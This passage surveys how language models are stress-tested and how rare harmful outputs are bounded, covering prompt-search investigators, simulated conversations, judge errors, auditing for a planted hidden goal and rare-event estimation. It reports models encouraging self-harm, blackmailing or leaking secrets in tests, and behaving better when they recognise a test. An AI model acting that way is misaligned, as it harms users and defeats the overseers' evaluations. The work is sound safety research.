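1. **Reversal.** It is easy to get a response from a prompt and hard to go the other way. Li and colleagues therefore collected ordinary prompts, recorded the target's responses, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response.
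2. **Preference training.** The investigator writes several prompts for each response. Training then makes it more likely to write those that gave the response a higher probability. This often made it settle on one trick, which was to ask the target to repeat the desired text.
3. **Repeated rounds with a penalty.** Each new round subtracts $\lambda\log p_{\text{old}}(x\mid y)$ from the reward, where $p_{\text{old}}$ combines the investigators from earlier rounds. Requests to repeat text now score badly, so the next investigator has to find something else, such as opening with a list of topics that leads naturally to the response. The final investigator is a mixture of all the rounds.

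The model that writes the responses goes through similar training, with the judge's score as its reward. The table shows how often the investigator produced the described behaviour when it could try 25 prompts.

| Training | False claims | Behaviour from the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| Reversal and preference training | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All three steps | 85.2% | 80.7% |

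These figures are shares of the descriptions, not of the target's answers. If each prompt independently had about a 7% chance of working, 25 tries would produce at least one success 85% of the time. Most of the success came from the first step. When Li and colleagues pooled 75 prompts from three rounds, the rate for false claims rose to 93%. They take this as a sign that different strategies work for different claims, though 75 tries would usually succeed more often than 25 even with a single strategy.

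Some of the successes are debatable. In one, the description was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of having been bitten, and the target continued in the same style. The judge counted this as a false claim, but many readers would call it fiction. The judge was also the same model as the target, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

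### Rare failures under ordinary requests

A modern chatbot may encourage self-harm so rarely that an investigator learns nothing from trial and error. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 responses and another once in 1,000. If the investigator sampled 100 responses to each, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no examples from the second prompt, so the investigator usually could not tell which prompt was more effective.

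Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk by Transluce's chief scientist, describes a way round this called the propensity bound. A separate model, the proposal model, writes the responses to be scored. A bound of this kind comes from a standard inequality, that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If $J(y)$ is the judge's score for a response, between 0 and 1, and $q$ is the proposal model's distribution, then

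$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim m(\cdot\mid x)}[J(y)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log m(y\mid x)+\log J(y)-\log q(y)\big].$$

The left-hand side measures how strongly the target tends towards the behaviour after prompt $x$. The right-hand side rises whenever a prompt makes the bad responses more likely, even if their probability only goes from one in a billion to one in a million. An investigator can therefore improve its prompts long before the target produces a single failure. But this requires access to the probability that the target assigns to a response it did not write, which many commercial products do not provide.

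According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used the bound to search models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found that some encouraged self-harm after ordinary-seeming prompts. In Schwettmann's example, the investigator posed as an anxious and depressed user asking for advice, and a Qwen model told the user to injure themselves as a reminder that they were alive.

Transluce extended the search to newer models in July 2026. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six models with downloadable weights, each produced by a single user message. One of its two search methods gradually altered prompts using information from inside the model, and the other generated and tested large numbers of prompts.

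Many of the prompts could have come from real users. In one, a user asked Nemotron 3 Ultra for a ritual to seal a lifelong promise between friends, and the model gave detailed instructions for both friends to injure themselves. In another, a user told Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that his medical bills were using up his parents' savings and asked how he could help his family. The model answered that the only loving act was to end his life, then gave him the number of a crisis line. Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who had asked about cleaning grout. Other failures were mostly harmless, such as making up the user's name.

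Chowdhury and colleagues measured how often each pattern occurs by sampling many new responses. Without this step, a prompt that caused a single failure by chance would look as bad as one that causes a failure every time. They found rates ranging from about 1% of responses to nearly all of them. They do not yet know why the prompts have these effects.

### Simulated conversations

A single-message test cannot detect a model that behaves well at first but misbehaves after ten messages. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in 2025, uses one model to play the user over several turns and to imitate software tools if the scenario needs them, while a judge scores the transcript. Petri explores many kinds of behaviour from short instructions, whereas its companion tool, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures one kind at a time. A researcher describes the behaviour, and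 Bloom generates scenarios that might bring it out and reports how often and how severely it occurred. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom's scores correlated strongly with their own scores and reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. They published results for four behaviours on 16 models.

In 2025, Anthropic audited OpenAI's models using simulated conversations and found some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in every model except o3. In August 2026, Transluce tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but that most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar writing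 tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent.

That difference may reflect how each failure looks in a transcript. An answer that recommends suicide is alarming on its own, but a well-written farewell note is harmful only because of what the user said several messages earlier, so a test that examined answers one at a time would miss the harm.

### Errors by the judge

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are real failures, and the judge catches 95% of them but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 real failures and 999 harmless responses, so only about 9% of the flagged responses would be real failures.

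Search makes a judge's errors a bigger problem because it looks for whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge wrongly flags some type of harmless answer, and that type is easier to produce than a real failure, the search will return mostly answers of that type. Chowdhury and colleagues found that their first judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm.

They corrected the judge by turning the description of each behaviour into a series of yes-or-no questions. People labelled transcripts that the search had found, and another language model rewrote the questions wherever the judge disagreed with their labels. They repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the human ones. Since the transcripts came from a search for responses that satisfied the draft questions, this procedure is better at removing false alarms than at finding failures the judge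 had overlooked.

Failures that the judge overlooks matter more when a search finds nothing. A judge that only checked for a crisis-line number would have passed the answer that told a man to end his life. A judge can make such errors even if its scores correlate strongly with people's, because the correlation is calculated over all the transcripts, and the judge can rank most of them correctly while misjudging one unusual kind. The judge may also share weaknesses with the target model. In *WeirdChat*, the judge was Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the six models under test. In Anthropic's audit of OpenAI's models, the judge was a version of Claude.

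### Comparing two models without a judge

A search can avoid the need for a judge by using text that people have already written. The probability that a language model gives to the actual next word measures how well it predicted that word. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses this probability to find slices of text on which one model predicts better than another. The method resembles Domino, which clusters images by their appearance and the model's errors.

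BehaviorBox represents each word in a text with 770 numbers. An existing language model supplies 768 of them, which describe the word and its context. The other two are the probabilities that the two models being compared gave to the word. These probabilities would have little influence among the other 768 numbers, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up to 70% of the total magnitude.

BehaviorBox then uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active components, to look for recurring features. The autoencoder has 3,000 components, about 50 of which are active for each word. For each component, BehaviorBox collects up to 50 words that activate it most, and keeps the group if the models' probabilities typically differ by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes what the words in each group have in common and checks its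 own description, and the researchers correct or discard bad descriptions.

They applied this to about 80 million words from websites, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. The usual overall measure is perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i)\Big),$$

where $p(w_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word. Lower is better. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.9, compared with 13.9 for the version trained further for chat. Even so, the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, which included narrative styles and particular grammatical constructions. OLMo 2 7B, from another developer, had almost the same perplexity as Llama 2 7B, but comparisons between these two families produced the most features of all. OLMo did better on certain separators, such as semicolons, and Llama on quotation marks and sequences of tabs.

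Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether such features predict what the models write. They chose eight strings, such as tabs and commas, that one 13-billion-parameter model predicted better than the other, and counted them in 500 texts generated by each model. For six of the eight, the model that predicted the string better also wrote it significantly more often.

None of these differences is harmful in itself. BehaviorBox only finds where two models differ, so somebody still has to decide whether a difference matters. It also covers only the kinds of text in the collection, and the researchers judged most of its findings by inspection. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) applies slices to a more practical problem by grouping test cases for programming agents, so that developers can check the groups where performance is most likely to have got worse after an update.

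### What an empty search is worth

As with planted slices, researchers can measure how much a search misses by running it on a model with a known problem. The post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a test in which one of Anthropic's agents had to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The agent could talk to the model, look through data and examine the model's internal calculations. It succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

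If a developer thought there was a 50% chance of such a goal before searching, a search by one agent that found nothing would reduce this only to 47%, by the same calculation as for Domino. A pooled search that found nothing would reduce it to 37%. Both figures are based on a single planted goal and could be quite different for another.

More runs help less if they all make the same mistakes. Four independent agents with a 13% chance each would find the goal 43% of the time, provided that someone always recognised the right answer among their reports. Many agents together found it only 42% of the time, which suggests that they tended to miss the same things or that correct findings got lost among wrong ones. Similarly, if an investigator has settled on asking for repetition, its thousandth prompt adds little to its first hundred.

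A search limited to one scenario can also mislead. *From 8B to Frontier*, a forum post, reports that Qwen 2.5 7B never resorted to blackmail in a standard test scenario, but leaked secrets in 49% of runs of another and enabled a person's death in 11% of runs of a third. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other recent models misbehaved in at most 1% of runs under every condition tested. This is better evidence of good behaviour than the absence of blackmail alone, but it covers only a few scenarios, which the models' developers may have known about.

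If a generator draws prompts independently and the judge is reliable, then after 2,000 conversations without a failure we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.15%. But this is the rate for the generator's conversations, and real users may write quite different ones. Schwettmann points out that the investigators learn which situations produce a behaviour, not how likely those situations are in the real world. Anthropic likewise says that its audit of OpenAI's models did not focus on how often the scenarios it tested would arise.

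A failure may not be worth a developer's time if no user would ever send the prompt that causes it. To find more relevant failures, *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of request instead of individual prompts. The search targets categories broad enough to occur in real use but specific enough to produce violations reliably. A failure across a category is less likely to depend on one odd choice of words.

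Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of real conversations, recognises a share $r$ of tests, and always behaves well in those. If recognition is otherwise unrelated to misbehaviour, the tests will show a rate of

$$p_{\text{measured}}=(1-r)\,p.$$

With $r=90\%$, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of real conversations would appear in only 0.1% of tests. The 2,000 clean conversations would then support a limit of 1.5% instead of 0.15%. The error would be larger if the scenarios most likely to cause misbehaviour were also the easiest to recognise as tests, which is plausible for elaborate stories about blackmail.

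In a more recent set of audits, Anthropic found signs in some runs that the model had recognised the test. It chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but acknowledges that this is "far from enough" to rule out subtler recognition. Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions being tested therefore gives only a lower bound on $r$, and the true correction could be much larger.

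A model's ability to recognise tests matters less for the failures that searches do find, because a model that suspects a test would normally behave better. It is also less of a concern in real conversations. OpenAI uses language models to look for misbehaviour across millions of real conversations, and found that those in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its published rules for models. The models doing the search also reported some problems that users did not seem to have noticed. This approach needs no invented prompts, but it can only find a failure after it has reached a user.

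## Bounding the probability of rare outputs from a language model

A search can show that a language model sometimes gives harmful answers, but not how often. To bound the failure rate, a developer can draw many answers at random, have a judge label each as harmful or harmless, and calculate which failure rates are consistent with the number of harmful answers.

### The cost of plain sampling

The standard calculation is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to language models. Suppose $k$ of $n$ independent answers are harmful. The upper end of the interval is the failure rate $\bar p$ at which a count of $k$ or lower would have a probability of only $\alpha/2$:

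$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\bar p^{\,i}(1-\bar p)^{n-i}=\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

The lower end is the rate at which a count of $k$ or higher would be equally unlikely. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If none of the answers is harmful, the lower end is zero and the upper end is

$$\bar p=1-\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

For 1,000 harmless answers and 99% confidence, this gives 0.53%.

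Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 5.3 million answers, all harmless. If one is harmful, the developer needs about 7.4 million. The result also applies only to one version of the model with one set of settings, including the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, sampling the same model with the same prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

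### Random prompts and random answers

The failure rate of a service depends both on which prompts users send and on which answers the model happens to draw. If $D$ is the distribution of prompts and $p(x)$ is the probability of a harmful answer to prompt $x$, the overall rate is

$$P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\,p(x)\,].$$

An overall failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in 1,000 answers, or that one prompt in 1,000 fails every time. Drawing one answer to each of many random prompts can't distinguish these cases, because both would produce about the same number of failures. Someone who wants a harmful answer would need about 1,000 tries in the first case, whatever the prompt, but only one in the second if they knew the right prompt.

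To certify $P$ with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a developer has to draw a new prompt from $D$ for each answer. Prompts found by auditing agents can't be used, because the agents select prompts that tend to cause failures. Drawing many answers to a few random prompts doesn't work either. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 answers to each of 100 prompts and all 100,000 are harmless. The sample still contains only 100 independent draws from $D$, so at 99% confidence, up to 5.2% of prompts could nearly always produce a harmful answer.

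### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate a rare event's probability from far fewer samples. The developer draws answers from an altered model that gives harmful ones more often, then corrects for the alteration. If $m(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, $q(y)$ is the altered model's, and $B$ is the set of harmful answers, then

$$\Pr_{y\sim m}[\,y\in B\,]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{m(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[y\in B]\right].$$

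Each harmful answer $y$ has weight $m(y)/q(y)$, and harmless answers have weight zero. Suppose a model can give only two harmful answers, A and B.

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Anything harmless | 0.9999 | 0.4 | counts as 0 |

The true failure rate is 0.0001. A hundred answers from the original model would have a 99% chance of including no harmful ones. A hundred from the altered model would include about 40 copies of A and 20 of B, which gives an estimate of (40 × 0.0002 + 20 × 0.0001)/100, or 0.0001. A real model has far too many possible harmful answers to list, but the calculation only needs the probabilities of the ones drawn.

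The estimate can be far off if the altered model gives some harmful answers much less often than the original does. Suppose the original model also gives a harmful answer C with probability 0.0005, and the altered model gives it with probability 0.0001. The true rate is now 0.0006. In 99% of cases, 100 draws from the altered model will miss C, and the estimate will be about 0.0001, a sixth of the true rate. In the other 1%, C appears with a weight of 5 and the estimate is about 0.05. The estimates average out to the true rate, but nearly all of them are too low.

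### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate $p(x)$ for individual prompts. They first measured how much testers can miss by looking at only one answer. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without tricks to get round the models' safety training. For each request they generated one "greedy" answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next word fragment, and 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

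| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which was a small language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 at random, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never gave a harmful one. The judge can't have made mistakes that often on Olmo-3-7B's answers, since only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer, but it may have been less reliable on other models' answers.

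Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling by adjusting each model's internal calculations so that it refused less often. They blended the altered model with the original, because the importance weights become erratic when the two differ too much. Estimates from 1,000 altered samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate probabilities near $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

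This comparison can't confirm much smaller estimates. At a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ (0.01%), 10,000 answers include one harmful answer on average, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for one failure in 10,000 answers is 0.00025% to 0.056%. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests whose ordinary samples contained no failures. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully with a probability of $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too low to check feasibly by sampling.

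Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers in fewer tries. An accurate bound for one prompt therefore can't be relied on when a user words the same request differently.

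The method also worked for ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts. Its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer. But the tests covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering, and altering a model requires access to its weights.

### Rare outputs over random prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the prompt is random and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The task, called low probability estimation, is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a certain property when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. Both the property and the distribution of prompts are exactly defined.

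Wu and Hilton used very small transformers, with one, two or four layers, so that they could measure the true rates of rare outputs. They defined eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of Python code fragments or English words, with each fragment drawn independently. The rare event was the model choosing one particular fragment as its next output. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution and selected fragments with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could then use only about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

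Two of the methods used importance sampling over prompts. ITGIS used the gradient to find which fragments tended to make the target more likely, and sampled those more often, choosing the fragment at each position independently. MHIS took a random walk through possible prompts, changing one fragment at a time and favouring prompts that gave the target a high score, so it could find fragments that make the target more likely only in combination.

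The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary random prompts, instead of looking for prompts that produced the target. The simpler one, GLD, fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then used the curve to calculate how often the target would have the highest score.

The more successful of the two extrapolation methods (QLD) splits the activation from each run into two parts and combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. With $n$ runs this gives $n^2$ combinations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. Suppose the target appears only if both parts are unusual, each in a way that happens once in 10,000 runs. The sample will contain about 6.6 runs with an unusual first part and 6.6 with an unusual second part. These make about 43 combinations that produce the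 target, or one in 100 million. This estimate is right if the two parts are independent, but far too high if the unusual parts never occur together, because the true rate is then zero.

Wu and Hilton scored the methods by a loss that depends on the ratio of the true rate $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average losses. The first row shows the best fixed guess, which does about as well as ordinary sampling could with so few runs.

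| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve (GLD) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations (QLD) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions (ITGIS) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk (MHIS) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find at least one prompt that produces the event. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input, where finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible but estimating the probability is easy if the output is treated as random. Extrapolation might also lead to new kinds of training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training on the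 failures that the search found, whereas training could lower an estimate from activations without finding any failures.

The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer who knew the true rates would not need to estimate them. They repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero:

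$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{a}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and a further weight makes the loss for a given relative error about the same at every true rate. The exponent $a$ controls the penalty for underestimates. When $a = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high. When $a = 2$, the loss is nearly the same as Wu and Hilton's.

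Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events because none of the prompts it sampled produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method, GA-AMLS, whose estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered from one target to another.

The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same loss as QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, QLD had a lower loss than GA-AMLS because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might reasonably prefer QLD for that reason.

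The measurements of the true rates were also imprecise for the rarest outputs. An event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. All the tests used single-fragment outputs from tiny models. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way of estimating risk, not certifying safety. GA-AMLS generates new activations instead of prompts, some of which may not correspond to any text.

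### Reaching a rare event in stages

GA-AMLS is based on multilevel splitting, which divides one very rare event into several more common ones. Suppose we want to know how often a model's answer exceeds 10,000 words. We could run 100 random prompts and keep the ten that produced the longest answers. We would then make small random changes to those prompts until we had 100 new ones whose answers were at least as long as the shortest of the ten, and repeat. If three rounds each kept a tenth of the prompts, and 30 of the next 100 answers exceeded 10,000 words, the estimate would be

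$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.3=0.0003.$$

Ordinary sampling would need about 3,300 prompts, on average, to produce one such answer. The changes to the prompts have to follow the original distribution, or the product will be the wrong probability.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, which applies this to models whose weights are not available. To build a prompt, RARETRAP draws a short list of random numbers, converts it into points in a second model's embedding space, and picks the word fragment nearest to each point. Small changes to the random numbers then give small changes to the prompt, and every prompt has a definite probability.

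Eshra and colleagues applied RARETRAP to ten models with public weights and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured excessively long answers and, in the ten public models, repetitive answers. Both waste computing power but are much easier to score than harm. They report that as few as 200 runs were enough to produce severe cases and estimate their probability.

The estimates varied considerably with the choice of the second model, because each one produces a different distribution of prompts. The method does not ensure that these prompts resemble what users write, so Eshra and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in practice.

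### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small test

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before release and then receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the small test to forecast how bad the worst prompt in the larger set will be. They measure the probability $p(x)$ for each test prompt and track how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows.

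Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of failure that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-c},$$

where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants. They estimate both by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in the test, after taking logarithms. For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Ten times as many prompts halved the exponent from 8 to 4. The forecast is then $10^{-2}$ for the worst prompt in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the worst in 100,000. A test that drew one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would very probably have found nothing, although the hundred-thousandth prompt might be one that fails a tenth of the time.

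The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a distribution approach one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel form, applies to the quantity $-\log(-\log p(x))$, which gives the equation above. They give reasons to expect the Gumbel form, but the ten highest values in one test are too few to confirm it.

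The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for information on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used up to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and for the versions of those models before safety training.

The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test prompts. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so a minority of large misses raised the average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

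In most of these tests, $p(x)$ was the probability of one fixed piece of text containing the dangerous information, or of a keyword in it, which takes only one run of the model to compute. This can be far below the probability of a harmful answer, because a model could give the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues addressed this problem with importance sampling. They used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the requests at random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both parts. Predicting the response to entirely new requests would be harder.

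Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives after release. If a new way of tricking the model spreads later, the ten worst test prompts contain no information about it.

### Sound bounds from the tree of possible answers

Sampling gives bounds on the probability that hold with a chosen confidence, and the other methods so far give estimates that may be wrong by an unknown amount. Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound for one prompt that is certain to be correct if the computer's arithmetic is accurate.

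They treat all the possible answers as a tree. The first word fragment is a choice among branches, each branch leads to the choices for the second fragment, and so on. The model gives a probability for every branch, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. If $y_i$ is the $i$-th fragment of an answer with $L$ fragments, then

$$m(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L} m(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

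Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If 2% of the answers that begin with "Sure" continue with a forbidden phrase, the probability of that path is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Nazeri and colleagues require that once an answer is harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, so the full 0.002 counts as harmful without any need to explore the rest of the branch.

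Adding up the harmful paths found so far gives a lower bound on the failure rate, because exploring more of the tree can only add to the total. Although Nazeri and colleagues use the tree only for this lower bound, it can also give an upper bound if the search adds up complete answers that are harmless. Let $H$ be the total probability of the harmful paths explored and $G$ the total probability of the complete harmless answers. Then

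$$H\;\le\; p(x)\;\le\; 1-G.$$

If $H$ is 0.002 and complete refusals beginning with "Sorry" have a total probability of 0.85, the true rate of harmful answers is between 0.002 and 0.15. The remaining 0.148 is the probability of unexplored answers, which could all be harmful or all be harmless.

Only the upper bound limits how often the model fails. A lower bound above zero proves that the model can fail, but as with any search, a lower bound of zero may just mean that the search explored the wrong branches.

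The upper bound is much harder to lower. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the explored harmless answers must account for more than 99.9999% of the total probability. Suppose the model gives the most likely next fragment a probability of 95% at every step. An answer made of 128 such fragments then has a probability of only 0.14%, and the remaining probability is spread over an enormous number of variations. The upper bound can get close to zero only if the model nearly always gives one of a few short refusals.

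Nazeri and colleagues guide their search with examples of harmful and harmless answers. They compare the model's activations on the two sets and explore likely branches whose activations resemble those of the harmful answers. Poor guidance makes the lower bound smaller, but the bound is still valid.

In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any answer containing a word from a short list was counted as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.0 found no harmful answers, which gave a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2% for the rate of harmful answers. The tree search proved that the rate was at least $4\times10^{-7}$. At a temperature of 0.2, it proved a lower bound of only $4\times10^{-19}$, which shows that harmful answers are possible but is too small to matter much in practice.

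The bounds can also be extremely loose. When asked for ways to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 8B used a listed word in 8.6% of answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 20.7%. The tree search's lower bound was $4\times10^{-9}$, millions of times too low. For failures this common, ordinary sampling estimates the rate much better.

### The prompt distribution and the judge

A bound on the overall failure rate holds only for the distribution of prompts the developer specified. If no prompt is more than $k$ times as common among real users as in that distribution, the real failure rate is at most $k$ times the bound. For example, if some prompts are up to 1,000 times as common among real users, a bound of one in a million becomes one in 1,000. An attacker who repeatedly sends a prompt that is rare in the specified distribution can make $k$ so large that the bound is useless.

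Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to every prompt the model could receive. If a prompt has a probability of $10^{-12}$ in that distribution, a bound below $10^{-12}$ on the probability of a catastrophe would show that the prompt doesn't always cause one. No feasible amount of sampling can give such a bound, which is one reason they want better estimation methods. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that no model could cause one by accident in response to a meaningless prompt.

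The choice of judge matters just as much. A word list like the one Nazeri and colleagues used flags a refusal that mentions a forbidden word and misses a harmful answer that contains none of them. It does meet their requirement that an answer judged harmful stays harmful as more text is added. A judge that evaluates meaning may not, because a paragraph that looks like instructions can turn out to be a quotation in a warning.

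Harmful answers that the judge passes are especially hard to rule out. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than one in a million of the passed answers are harmful, people would have to read a random sample of 5.3 million of them and find none harmful.

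## Proving a small transformer's accuracy from its weights

Most bounds on a language model's rare outputs come from sampling its answers. Arguing from the weights is useful because a network can contain failures that no efficient test of its behaviour would reveal. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026), a sound check that uses only outputs may need about as many queries as there are inputs.

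In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove such arguments for very small transformers. Each model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starting points. Each has about 8,300 weights, fewer than a single aircraft network has, and saw less than 2.5% of the possible inputs in training. On average, the models get 99.92% of all inputs right.

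The claim to prove is a lower bound $b$ on this accuracy:

$$\frac{\text{number of inputs the model gets right}}{64^4}\;\ge\; b.$$

This proof covers every input the model can receive, not just those near one photograph. Bound propagation doesn't require knowing what a network has learned, but Gross and colleagues first worked out how their models find the largest number, then used this knowledge to shorten the proof. The field of mechanistic interpretability aims to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

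Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design. People prove this theorem once. The second part is a run of that calculation on one model's weights. Nearly all the length is in the second part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting its arithmetic operations. They leave rounding errors to later work.

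### How the model finds the largest number

The model gives each of the four numbers a share of its attention. Each number then adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score. Write $t_1,\dots,t_4$ for the input and $q$ for the last number, $t_4$. Leaving out some small terms that depend on the order of the numbers, the score of answer $j$ is

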